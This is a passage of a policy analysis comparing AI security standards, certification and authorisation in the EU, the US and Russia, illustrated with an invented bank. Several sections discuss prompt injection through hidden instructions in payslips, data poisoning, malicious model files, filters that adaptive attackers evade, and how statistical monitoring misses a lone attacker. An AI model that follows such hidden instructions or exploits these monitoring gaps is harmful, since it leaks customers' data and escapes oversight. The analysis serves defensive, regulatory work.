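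Other provisions partly make up for the weak wording. Developers must test every model before they release it, and developers and operators must repeat evaluations of released models they intend to use. A cautious reader could conclude that each retrained model needs a test, but the standard does not clearly rule out treating retraining as routine maintenance and skipping the test.

### How to judge conformance

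ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard. In January 2026 the British trade association techUK described it as still in development in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. A bank that wanted to claim conformance in early 2026 therefore had a list of requirements but no finished official method for checking them. ETSI's article *A world first* (May 2026) mentions an implementation guide and a mapping to the AI Act, but not TS 104 216.

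Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples for several kinds of system, including a chatbot, a fraud detector and a freely available language model. He expects the guide to help people write test plans, but he deliberately leaves out how to verify each provision because standards bodies have their own process for that.

Some provisions are easy to turn into tests. An assessor could download a component and check its hash, or pick 100 web pages from the training data and ask for the record of each. To check permissions, the assessor could list everything the assistant can access and ask the bank to justify each item.

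The requirement that a system should "withstand adversarial AI attacks" is much harder to test. It is mandatory (a "shall"), but ETSI does not specify the attacker, the number of attempts or an acceptable failure rate. Kurakin and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the attacker, so two assessors acting in good faith could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A useful conformance document would have to specify at least how much effort the tester must make. Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008, Fraunhofer FOKUS's example of a different approach, would also need an agreed measure to monitor.

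### Why the standard does not prove compliance with the AI Act

EN 304 223 is a European Standard but not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. According to the European Ombudsman, a standard becomes harmonised when the European Commission requests it, a recognised body writes it, and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, which happens only after a favourable review.

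The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that ETSI is one of three bodies that can write harmonised standards, along with CEN and CENELEC. For the AI Act, however, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is responding to the Commission's request, and a presentation published by the Council of the EU lists cybersecurity among the standards the committee is writing. ETSI cites the AI Act only as background reading, and Estonia's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard lists no EU directive or regulation that the standard supports.

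ETSI nevertheless promotes the standard as a way to help implement the Act's cybersecurity provisions. This is reasonable as long as nobody treats following the standard as legal proof of compliance. The bank could include its threat model, permission list and test results in the technical documentation that the Act requires, but it would have to explain why they satisfy Article 15. A bank that followed a cited standard could start with a presumption that it complies.

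### Certificates from Singapore, Germany and a private company

A few schemes already let an outsider assess AI security, though they examine different things. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore runs two marks for organisations. Cyber Essentials is mainly for smaller organisations, while Cyber Trust has several levels and is for larger or more digital ones. In 2025 the agency extended both to cover AI. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published AIC4, its criteria for AI cloud services, in 2021. HITRUST, an American company that began in healthcare security, launched a certification for AI systems in late 2024.

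| Scheme | What it covers | Who assesses | What the result leaves open for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's marks | An organisation's security practices, including its use of AI | Certification bodies appointed by the agency | Whether the bank's assistant resists a particular attack |
| AIC4 | A cloud service that uses machine learning | An independent auditor, who writes a report | A model that the bank downloads and runs itself |
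| HITRUST | A deployed AI system and the security around it | An approved outside assessor; HITRUST reviews the work and issues the certificate | Attacks that the required controls and tests do not cover |

In an AIC4 report, the auditor describes the service, the tests and any deviations, and the customer decides whether they are acceptable, so the report is not strictly a certificate. It takes more effort to read than a logo, but a competent reader learns more from it. The criteria cover data quality, bias and explainability as well as security. They predate the term "prompt injection", so a customer buying an assistant that reads documents would need to ask about that attack separately.

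HITRUST adds as many as 44 AI requirements to one of its ordinary security assessments, so a company can't get the AI certificate while neglecting its passwords and servers. Of the three, HITRUST comes closest to approving the bank's actual installation. Singapore's marks are better suited to a small firm that uses AI tools made by others and mostly needs its staff to use them carefully.

Certificate counts are a poor way to compare uptake. One Singapore mark can cover a whole company, while an AIC4 report covers one cloud service, and a firm with a mark may hardly use AI. More informative measures would be the share of AI systems handling sensitive data that have passed an outside assessment, and the number of applicants that failed.

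Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, describes new schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management. Buyers should check what "performance" includes, because a model can summarise ordinary payslips accurately and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a payslip.

### Do voluntary rules reach those who need them?

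The best argument for voluntary rules is speed. The British text went from a public draft to a European Standard in 19 months. In December 2026, prEN 18282 was still a draft and the legal duty it supports was a year away. A voluntary text can also spread across borders without a treaty. ETSI has compared its requirements with American and Singaporean guidance, so a company that sells in several countries can reuse much of its work.

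Of the 65 organisations that answered DSIT's question about costs and other effects, 62% expected some, but very few gave figures. Some respondents agreed with DSIT that regulation would be a burden, particularly for smaller companies. A small firm can start with the cheapest measures, such as checking hashes and removing unnecessary permissions, which probably prevent more harm than extensive documentation.

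A minority of respondents wanted binding requirements at once. DSIT answered that 80% had supported its plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, but that was 80% of the 116 people and organisations who chose to respond, many of them trade associations. People who reply to a government consultation on AI security are likely to care about the subject already, so we can infer little from their support about a firm that has never heard of data poisoning. Publication in 30 countries also doesn't show that anyone has changed a system.

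The incentives are also uneven, as they are with self-assessment under the AI Act. A voluntary code is weakest where the harm falls mainly on a bank's customers. An optional certificate does not help much, because a bank that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

Voluntary rules seem useful for working out and spreading basic measures, but not as the only protection for people outside the organisation. Customers can make them binding by contract. A bank could refuse to buy a model without published hashes, training-data records and independent tests, and a government could do the same on a larger scale. Some respondents suggested that the British government use its purchasing in this way, and others wanted a certificate for following the code. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reports that the government's plans of October 2026 also include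 changes to legislation. The most useful change to the code itself would be to make independent testing a "shall" requirement for systems that can seriously harm outsiders.

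## The United States: security controls and authorisation for government systems

The United States makes security rules binding mainly by applying them to the systems its government uses and buys. Federal law requires agencies to protect their information systems, including those that contractors run for them, and a responsible official must authorise each system before it goes into use. No comparable federal law covers AI systems in general. If the invented bank were American, it could start using its credit-scoring model without this authorisation, but a federal agency that lent money to small businesses and used the same two models would need it.

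### From categories to authorisation

Agencies follow NIST's Risk Management Framework. DoD (2025), the American defence department, explains how to apply it to AI in a "tailoring guide" for its own staff and contractors. After some preparation, the invented loan agency would go through six steps:

1. Categorise. The agency rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. Leaked loan files might rate as moderate and a day's outage as low. For most civilian systems the highest of the three ratings counts, so this system is moderate.
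2. Select. The agency takes the moderate baseline from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, and tailors it by adding, changing or dropping controls for stated reasons.
3. Implement. Engineers put the controls in place. For example, they limit which records the assistant can open.
4. Assess. An assessor reads the documents, interviews staff and tests whether the controls work.
5. Authorise. A senior official reads the security plan, the assessor's findings and a list of unfixed weaknesses, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A positive decision is called an authorisation to operate.
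6. Monitor. The agency watches for attacks and changes, and reviews its controls regularly.

The official has a good deal of freedom in the fifth step. If a scan finds a serious flaw that nobody can fix in time, the official can refuse authorisation or explain in writing why the system should run anyway. In some cases, DoD allows officials to accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if they document and justify the exception.

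### One system in one setting

DoD states that the system hosting an AI model needs an authorisation to operate, but the model itself does not. The model goes through a shorter process called Assess Only, which collects evidence about where the model came from, how its developers trained it, and what scans and security tests found. This evidence becomes part of the host system's file, and the model does not receive a certificate.

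Suppose the loan agency's assistant only summarises documents, and a second agency wants to use the same assistant and let it send email. Under what DoD calls reciprocity, the second agency can reuse the first one's evidence instead of repeating tests, but its own official has to check whether that evidence fits the new use. Tests of an assistant without email access would reveal little about what a hidden instruction could make it send. American authorisation therefore accounts for differences between a product and a particular installation of it better than a product certificate can.

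DoD also requires a written agreement between an AI system's owner and the owner of any outside system it interacts with. One reason is that the outside system's security staff might otherwise mistake the AI system's activity for an intruder's.

The method is weaker when the agency replaces the model. According to DoD, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation, although the official can demand one and a change in risk should lead to one. A new language model could be much more likely than the old one to follow hidden instructions, even though the servers around it stay the same. If staff treat the replacement as routine, the official may never learn that the risk has changed.

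Much of the evidence in the DoD guide comes from scans for known software flaws. These scans can find an outdated library but not a backdoor in a model's weights. DoD calls scanning only one element of risk management and says there is no "one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough.

The defence department has since announced a new five-phase method with more automation and continuous monitoring. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* describes it as the Pentagon's replacement for the Risk Management Framework. The tailoring guide, published two months before the announcement, still follows the older method.

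### Controls adapted to AI

SP 800-53 covers all kinds of information systems, so an agency has to work out for itself how each control applies to a model. To help, NIST is writing "overlays", which are ready-made selections of controls, with guidance, for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The project's name referred to "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it because a presidential order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

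The overlay for predictive AI has progressed furthest. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline with 11 worked examples of controls and a longer list of candidate controls. One of its two sample uses is a model that screens job applicants' CVs. This is quite similar to loan scoring, because in both cases outsiders supply the input and the organisation later updates the model on the results. The last column of the table applies three of the controls to the invented loan agency.

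| Control | Usual meaning | NIST's additions for predictive AI | Example at the loan agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Users and programs get only the access they need | Separate identities for the software that trains, runs and monitors the model, each limited to certain data and files | The program that scores applications cannot change the old loan files |
| Impact analyses | Staff study a change before they make it | The study includes the model's behaviour, which a minor change in settings could alter significantly | Staff repeat the evasion tests after updating a software library |
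| Preventing exfiltration | Data cannot leave the system without permission | Protection covers information that leaks through ordinary use of the model; tests look for data an attacker may have planted to extract more | Testers try to work out from the scores who once borrowed |

Six of the 11 worked controls, including the one on exfiltration, are not in the moderate baseline. An agency that applied only the baseline would miss them, so pointing them out is useful.

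However, NIST doesn't change the wording of the requirement in any of the 11. For vulnerability scanning, it recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals based on risk. All its other advice on AI is in the explanatory discussion that accompanies each control. An assessor who checked only the requirements could pass an agency that had ignored this advice.

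The outline also lets each organisation define its own quality metrics, much as the EU AI Act does, instead of setting a pass mark. NIST expects organisations not to deploy a model that misses their metrics, which can include resilience against known attacks.

NIST suggests checking inputs for system commands in the way that software detects database commands typed into web forms. This is sensible for the fields of a loan application, but it will be hard to apply to generative AI, such as an assistant that reads a payslip, because, as David C argues, a language model has no firm boundary between data and instructions.

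NIST planned to publish drafts of the first two volumes (a general introduction and the predictive overlay) by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. In early December 2026, the newest document listed on the project's page was still the January outline. The volume on agents is planned last, although agents can do the most damage when an attack succeeds. For now, an agency whose assistant sends email has to adapt the general controls itself.

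NIST has also released a preliminary draft of a broader document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a voluntary guide that describes the results a security programme should achieve. Only one of the profile's three parts, "Secure", concerns the protection of AI systems. The other two cover the use of AI in cyber defence and attacks that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives power grids that balance their loads with AI as an example of the systems "Secure" covers. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

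The profile should help a manager notice a neglected area, such as planning for incidents that involve a model, but it is too general for an assessor to use as grounds for failing a particular system. Organisations can choose which parts of the profile and the overlays to adopt, if any, unless an agency or a contract makes them binding.

### How the requirements reach suppliers

If the loan agency rents its assistant from a cloud company, it will normally look for a service authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme for cloud security. The company goes through one assessment against controls from SP 800-53, and many agencies can reuse the result, though each still authorises its own use of the service.

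DoD accepts a FedRAMP authorisation as sufficient for public information, but requires additional controls for sensitive unclassified information. It also expects a separate assessment of any model that runs in the cloud, so the FedRAMP authorisation of the service hosting a vendor's chatbot is little evidence that the chatbot resists prompt injection.

Congress added requirements specific to AI in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the defence department 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI systems. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, tampering, data leakage, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which someone hides malicious code in a model file so that the code runs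 when a user loads the file. The list is more up to date than Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but the provision binds only the department.

Section 1513 of the same act requires the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, and then to make the contractors that develop, deploy, store or host such systems follow it, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The framework covers training data, source code and model weights. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should offer protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress also told the department to weigh the framework's security benefits against how much it would slow AI development.

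Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that Section 1513 sets no deadline for putting the framework into effect. The department only had to update Congress on its progress by 16 June 2026.

### The suspended contractor certificate

Congress wants the AI framework to extend existing programmes and names the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors adequately protect sensitive government information on their own networks. Contractors assessed themselves in the first phase, but from 10 November 2026 many would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor.

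The defence department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, suspended that second phase on 13 July, citing the cost and the barriers for smaller companies (Department of War, 2026). It kept the self-assessments. As a result, the certification programme on which Congress has told the department to build its AI requirements currently requires no outside certificates.

More than 1,100 contractors and others responded to the department's request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also wants to rely less on assessments that capture a single moment. Her criticism applies even more to AI systems, since a new model or a newly published attack can invalidate last month's test result. Federal News Network's *RFI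 offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme in October.

There is some evidence that self-assessment isn't working well. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that contractors' scores have reached a record high but that the contractors doubt them. Travis, in *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC*, argues that nothing can replace third-party verification and that the defence industry has already tried self-assessment and failed. He heads the body that accredits CMMC assessors, so he has an interest in outside assessment, but the contractors' doubts support his argument.

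Even a fully working CMMC would not test for most attacks on AI systems. A contractor could protect its network well and still deliver a model that follows instructions hidden in a document. To cover such attacks, the framework under Section 1513 would have to add tests of the model or the system around it.

GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a new board in the department that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it. The board could therefore presumably waive parts of the tailoring guide, but not the duties that Congress wrote into the defence act.

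### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is about AI and cybersecurity, but it contains few requirements for securing AI systems. Most of it directs agencies to defend government computers better, partly by using AI.

The order gave several agencies 30 days to act. The Treasury, for example, had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The cybersecurity agency CISA had to make security tools easier to get for organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks. An American version of the invented bank might therefore receive help, but the order gives it no new duty.

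The order also set a 60-day deadline for two measures on the most capable models:

- A classified set of tests measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

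These tests measure what a model could do to other systems, not whether the model itself withstands attack. A model that scores low because it is poor at hacking might still be very easy to hijack through a payslip.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed version is narrower than one prepared for May, which the president postponed after technology executives objected. A presidential memorandum from the same month also relies on cooperation. According to Mondaq, it directs defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies that can include joint red-teaming and better security for data centres.

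### Medical devices

Medical devices, unlike most private products, are subject to binding security rules. Since 2023, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to refuse an application to sell a new device if its maker has not dealt with cybersecurity. The law applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, supply updates, and list the device's software components.

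The statute does not mention AI, but its general wording covers a device that uses a model to read X-rays. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA lists data poisoning, evasion, model theft and data leakage among the threats to AI devices, and recommends that makers explain how they address them. FDA guidance is not binding, so a maker can use another approach, but it still has to convince the reviewer that the device is reasonably secure.

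This differs from federal authorisation because the FDA reviews the evidence before the product goes on sale and approves a product that many hospitals will use. It cannot know how each hospital will connect the device. If a hospital lets outsiders upload images directly to the device, an attacker could get in by a route the maker may not have tested.

### Flexible controls and uneven assessments

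Tailoring makes sense because the damage from an attack depends on what the system can do. The loan agency might reasonably accept a 5% success rate for hidden instructions against an assistant that only drafts summaries for an official to check, but not against one that can email loan files to anyone. A single national pass mark for the model would be too strict for the first assistant or too lax for the second.

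But two agencies with identical systems can also reach opposite decisions for bad reasons. DoD lets each of its organisations set its own risk tolerance for AI. One assessor might replay 300 old attacks while another hires people to invent new ones, and both would report testing for prompt injection. Experiments by Kurakin and colleagues showed that the same model could perform very differently in these two kinds of test.

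NIST could reduce the problem without setting a pass mark by requiring every assessment to describe the attacker and state the number of attempts. An official who received a report of 300 old attacks would then at least know how weak the evidence was, and a second agency could judge whether to reuse it.

Authorisation has one clear advantage over the EU's self-assessment because a named official accepts the risk. If the assistant leaks loan files, investigators can find out who approved it and on what evidence. However, the official usually works for the organisation that wants the system, so the incentives favour approval, as they do in self-assessment.

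The larger gap is in the private sector. An American bank must protect customer data under general financial rules, but no federal law specifically requires it to test a credit-scoring model for evasion or poisoning. The government's purchasing power partly makes up for this, because a company that sells an assistant to agencies may well give its other customers the same protections, since maintaining two versions costs money. But this does not help when a bank builds a model for its own use, and state laws on the largest AI developers do not cover that model either.

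## Russia: binding rules for state systems and state certification

Russia, like the United States, applies its binding security rules for AI mainly to systems that the state uses. The regulator FSTEC writes most of these rules and certifies security products. According to ЦИБИТ (2025), a Russian information security firm, FSTEC handles technical protection other than encryption, and the FSB, the domestic security service, handles encryption.

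Suppose a Russian regional agency lends to small businesses and uses the same two models as the invented bank. Several documents would be relevant to it, and they differ greatly in legal force.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| FSTEC Order 117 | Binding since 1 March 2026 | State and municipal systems, and some contractors |
| FSTEC's methodological document of 12 April 2026 | Official detail on how to carry out the order | The same bodies, and critical infrastructure |
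| AI amendments to Order 117 | Proposal, planned for 1 March 2027 | The same bodies as the order |
| New order on personal data | Proposal | Every organisation that processes personal data |
| Bank of Russia's AI guidance | Recommendation | Financial firms |
| The industry consortium's testing method | Voluntary | Anyone who tests an AI system |
| Register of trusted AI, certificates for models | Proposals | Mainly state systems and critical infrastructure |

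### Certified products and attested systems

FSTEC certifies products, such as firewalls and programs that detect changed files, and the certificate applies wherever a customer installs the product. Attestation confirms that one installed system, with its own network, settings and users, meets the requirements for its security class. A product certificate cannot replace attestation, because an agency could buy only certified products and still leave a default password on one of them.

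The class depends on how much damage an incident could do and on whether the system is federal, regional or local. Груздев (2025) sets out the scheme in *Новые Требования 117-го Приказа ФСТЭК России к защите информации в ГИС*, training slides for customers of his company, which sells authentication products. If a leak of loan files would do medium damage, the regional agency's system is in K2, the middle class. If some files are marked "for official use", the system moves up to K1, the top class.

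The class determines the minimum "trust level" of the certified products in the system: level 4 for K1, 5 for K2 and 6 for K3, where a lower number is stricter. Korotkova and Selifanov (2026) point out in *Разработка подхода к автоматизации выбора мер защиты ГИС в переходный период* that FSTEC has 13 sets of requirements for particular types of product, which omit important types such as vulnerability scanners. Products of the missing types are certified only for their trust level, which does not describe what a product can do.

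This matters for AI because many of the relevant products are new. A company might sell the agency a filter that scans payslips for hidden instructions. If FSTEC had no functional requirements for such filters, a certificate would not show how many hidden instructions the filter catches. Vitkova's *Оценка декларируемых показателей моделей машинного обучения в средствах защиты информации на объектах КИИ* finds a similar gap for security products that themselves contain machine learning, which she estimates make up 20% to 50% of all security products. Their models have no generally accepted metrics, so mostly FSTEC's general requirements apply.

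The class also does not depend on how the agency's own model behaves. If the agency switched to a language model that is much easier to deceive, its system would still be K2 and need products of trust level 5.

### Whom Order 117 binds

Order 117 replaced a 2013 order that mostly concerned state information systems. According to Korotkova and Selifanov, the new order covers state information systems with restricted information, other systems of state bodies, systems of state enterprises and institutions, and municipal systems. Груздев adds the systems of contractors that receive information from state systems. He counts 874 federal state systems, about 3,300 regional ones and more than 100,000 local ones.

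The hypothetical bank is a private company, so the order would not normally bind it. But a software firm that ran the loan agency's assistant and received the agency's loan files would have to comply.

Order 117 covers only protection without encryption, according to ibtrans.ru's *As of March 1, 2026, the Requirements for protecting information* (2026). The FSB's separate encryption rules for state systems are also called Order 117. According to ibtrans.ru's *Application of new requirements for information protection in state information systems* (2026), state bodies must first write their own security policies, standards and procedures, and any system they create after 1 March 2026 must follow the order on protection without encryption.

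The agency must also calculate a score for its current level of protection every six months and assess the maturity of its security processes every two years. It must send FSTEC each result, and its attestation documents, within five working days. The state therefore sees far more of an approved system than under the EU's self-assessment, where authorities may never examine the file, but the scores are useful only if they reflect the attacks that matter.

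Operators also have between 24 hours and seven days to fix a vulnerability. That is reasonable for a software library with a published update. But a week is too short to stop a language model from following hidden instructions, so the agency would have to restrict what the assistant can do instead.

### Paragraphs 60 and 61

The order lists protecting information when using AI among its mandatory activities and covers it in paragraphs 60 and 61. Basharin's *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* summarises these paragraphs for testers. Paragraph 60 requires protecting data, models, parameters and processes. For the loan agency, these would include the old loan files, the downloaded language model, the scoring model's weights and the yearly retraining.

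Paragraph 61 calls for statistical criteria to detect unreliable answers, and for a response to such answers. This is unusual among the five jurisdictions because it covers the model's output in daily use, whether an attacker or an ordinary error made the answer unreliable.

To meet the requirement, the agency could have staff compare 100 randomly chosen payslips each week with the figures that the assistant took from them. Suppose the assistant normally misreads 2% of payslips, so that staff expect two errors. They could set the alarm at seven errors, because seven or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks. When the alarm goes off, the agency would stop sending the assistant's figures to the scoring model until somebody has found the cause.

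If one applicant in ten used a payslip template with a working hidden instruction, the expected number of errors would rise to about 12, and the alarm would have a roughly 95% chance of going off in the first week. If only one applicant used it, the staff would probably not pick that payslip for their sample, and even if they did, one more error would not reach the threshold. A statistical criterion can detect a widespread attack or a model that has got worse, but it is nearly useless against one careful fraudster or an attack that succeeds once and emails out customer records.

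### FSTEC's April document and its August draft

The full list of protective measures is not in the order but in FSTEC's methodological document of 12 April 2026, *The composition and content of measures and measures to protect information*. The document applies to state bodies, enterprises and institutions and to organisations that run critical infrastructure. Korotkova and Selifanov count 96 measures and 18 activities in it, and say that operators must document how they carry out 42 of the measures and 15 of the activities. Basharin identifies paragraph 3.18 as the part on AI.

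Much of the document's approach would suit an AI system unchanged. Lidings' *FSTEC Details Security Measures* (2026), a law firm's note on the February draft, lists its principles, which include giving each user the minimum access rights, offering users as few interfaces as possible, dividing a system into segments and recording what happens in each. If the loan agency treated its assistant as a user, the limit on access rights would stop the assistant from opening other applicants' files.

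On 24 August FSTEC proposed to write AI measures of this kind into Order 117 itself. According to *ФСТЭК ужесточит требования к защите ИИ в госинформационных системах* (Mikolenko, 2026), this would be the order's first detailed regulation of AI security. Operators would have to keep AI models in a separate segment of their infrastructure, with strong multi-factor login and minimal user rights. They would also have to keep logs and analyse them, whereas ETSI only recommends the analysis.

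If a model handles restricted information or performs an important function, the operator would also have to:

- control access to the model
- filter its inputs and outputs
- limit the number of requests
- restrict and monitor what the model can do

For AI agents, operators would have to prevent unauthorised effects on the system's resources and manage the agents' access rights. If a contractor provides the AI service, the operator would set the protective measures in its internal standards.

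In *Дайджест ИБ-регулирования. Июль–сентябрь 2026*, a digest on the blog of the security company SearchInform, Antipov (2026) expects the access limits and input restrictions to prevent prompt injection. That seems too optimistic. A separate segment does not keep out a payslip with hidden instructions, because the payslip reaches the assistant by the permitted route. Adaptive attackers also got most of their injections past all four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested. The limits on agents' rights, which are similar to those in the ETSI standard, are much more valuable.

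The cost of the measures is uncertain. In its explanatory note to the draft, FSTEC predicts no additional federal spending. Sergei Shcherbakov, technical director of the software company Stakhanovets, told Mikolenko that products would need extra computing power to record the content of every question and answer. He roughly estimates that this could raise prices by between a few per cent and 20%. The public consultation ended on 15 September, and Antipov's digest still described the text as a draft in October.

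Another FSTEC draft, from July, would also apply to the invented bank. It sets out measures to protect personal data in any information system, including during processing with AI, and would replace a 2013 order. CNews, in *В России введут требования к защите персональных данных при использовании ИИ* (2026), reports that the state register lists more than 2.6 million organisations that process such data. The draft defines three levels of protection, each with a basic set of measures. An organisation can adapt these to its own systems but must then check whether they cover the threats it faces. CNews expected the order to take effect on 1 September, but Antipov still described it as a draft five weeks later.

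### The consortium's testing method

The order and the April document state what operators must protect, but a tester needs specific things to check. An industry group, the Consortium for Research on the Security of AI Technologies, has written a method for this. Basharin of Swordfish Security, who leads the responsible working group, describes 117 requirements across nine stages of an AI system's life. The match with the order's number is a coincidence, and the method is not an FSTEC document. It draws on Order 117, FSTEC's threat database and the April document, together with American guidance from NIST and lists from OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software weaknesses.

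Basharin puts 99% of the requirements in six of the nine stages, which leaves about one requirement for the other three combined.

Few organisations could check all 117 requirements at once, so the working group selected about 25 key ones. It put regulators' requirements first, then attacks with irreversible consequences, such as poisoning or a leak of personal data, and then the most common attacks. The table shows what testers check in each phase, with examples for the loan agency.

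| Phase | What the key requirements cover | Example at the loan agency |
|---|---|---|
| Data and labelling | Poisoning, personal data, approved sources, a list of components, signed versions | Find out which shop or broker each past loan came through |
| Training and deployment | Safety of pre-trained models, the computing environment, signatures, bias and vulnerabilities | Check the signature of the language model before installing it |
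| Operation | Input and output filters, robustness, false answers, protection of parameters and interfaces, overload and theft of data | Try to make the assistant email a loan file to an outsider |

Basharin estimates that software can do 70% to 80% of the work. People have to do the rest, including threat modelling, approving data sources and planning attacks with several steps. One of his example attacks starts with prompt injection, makes the model use a tool and ends with data leaving the system. This is probably the most important test in the method for the agency's assistant, so an agency that ran only the automatic tests could miss its main risk.

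The working group still plans to add tests for manipulated document stores and for agents. It also wants to define levels of trust and separate profiles for minimal, corporate and critical-infrastructure use. Without such levels, one tester could check 25 requirements and another 117, and both could report having used the method.

### The Bank of Russia's criteria for suppliers

A private bank has more freedom. In the guidance that contains its threat list, the Bank of Russia recommends that financial firms write their own method for deciding whether to trust a supplier's data and models or open-source components. It suggests 14 factors, among them:

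- whether the infrastructure that holds the data and the model has passed a conformity assessment
- whether the supplier pays outside researchers for finding flaws in the model
- whether it has a threat model that includes inside as well as outside attackers
- whether it regularly provides audit reports and the results of penetration tests
- whether it can trace where its data came from
- whether its process for developing the model has a security assessment or certificate

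The certificates on the list cover the infrastructure and the development process (GOST R 56939-2024 is the Russian standard for secure development), but not the model. The Bank of Russia lets each firm set the weight of each factor and the pass mark.

The criteria work best for a supplier that has a contract with the bank and wants to keep it. The developer of the invented bank's free language model is unlikely to send regular audit reports or open its servers to inspection, so the model might satisfy only a few factors. The bank could still test the model and do its own risk assessment, which is one of the 14 factors.

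The Bank of Russia's guidance refers directly to FSTEC certification in one place, where it recommends that firms use FSTEC-certified tools to protect the integrity of suppliers' data and models along the whole supply chain. These tools serve much the same purpose as the hashes in the ETSI standard and fail to detect the same backdoors.

The guidance also contains two inexpensive precautions. If a supplier trains a model on the bank's data, the bank should send it cleaned, anonymised or synthetic data. This is prudent because, according to Antipov's digest, a Moscow court has for the first time treated passing data to an AI service as a leak. The contract should also make the supplier liable for security failures and require it to report flaws and incidents promptly.

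### Proposals for a register of trusted AI

Since 2024, a presidential decree has defined "trusted" AI technologies as those that meet security standards, follow principles of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics, and exclude any possibility of harm to people. Zharova (2025), in *Правовые аспекты искусственного интеллекта в обеспечении национальной безопасности*, explains that the state requires trusted technologies wherever the use of AI could harm national security, and that the decree also calls for a system to assess whether AI meets legal requirements.

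No test could show that a model excludes any possibility of harm. Zharova also finds that Russian law and standards explain only objectivity and non-discrimination, and don't define the principle of ethics. A 2020 national standard has a much weaker definition of a trusted system, as one that its users, and regulators where necessary, trust to do its job, so a supplier could meet this definition with a good reputation.

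Order 117 lets operators use trusted AI technologies when they monitor their security, but Los objects in *О становлении отечественной системы сертификации технологий ИИ* that there is also no official register of these technologies. A work plan scheduled the register's concept for April 2025 and its design for December 2025.

Chechulin, in *От угроз к доверию*, proposes how a register might grade AI systems. He is a computer security researcher in St Petersburg and a member of the consortium. Assessors would give data, models and software between 0 and 2 points on each of several criteria, such as the owner's record, openness and resistance to attack. They would take a weighted average of the criteria for each component, and then combine the three averages, *D* for data, *M* for models and *S* for software:

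trust score = 3 × (*w*₁*D* + *w*₂*M* + *w*₃*S*), where *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 1

The score runs from 0 to 6. Level 6 would allow unrestricted use in critical settings such as medical diagnosis, level 5 would suit credit scoring, and level 4 would suit assistants that handle documents. A system with several models would get the score of its least trusted model. State bodies and companies would decide for themselves which level they need.

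Averaging the criteria can let a system pass with a zero on one of them. Suppose a credit-scoring system gets full marks for its data and software, and its model gets full marks on five of six criteria but 0 for resistance to attack, because nobody except the developer has tested whether an attacker, such as a broker, could manipulate it. With equal weights, the model's average is 10/6, or 1.67, and the system's score is 2 + 1.67 + 2 = 5.67, which meets the level required for credit scoring. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this.

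The score for resistance also depends mainly on who tested the model. A model gets 0 points if only its developer tested it, 1 if it passed on an automated test range, and 2 if a laboratory or certification body checked it. This gives developers a reason to seek outside tests, but Chechulin does not specify which attacks the laboratory must try or how many may succeed.

Some official plans go beyond information security. Realnoe Vremya's *AI will be trained on government data* describes a government plan to develop software that checks AI systems for threats to the state's security and defence. In July 2026 the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a law on support for AI that creates the categories of "sovereign" and "national" models, according to CNews. To get either status, a model will have to pass a check against "spiritual and moral values", CNews reported in August. Neither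 status is evidence that a model is secure, because a model with approved values could still follow an instruction hidden in a document such as a payslip.

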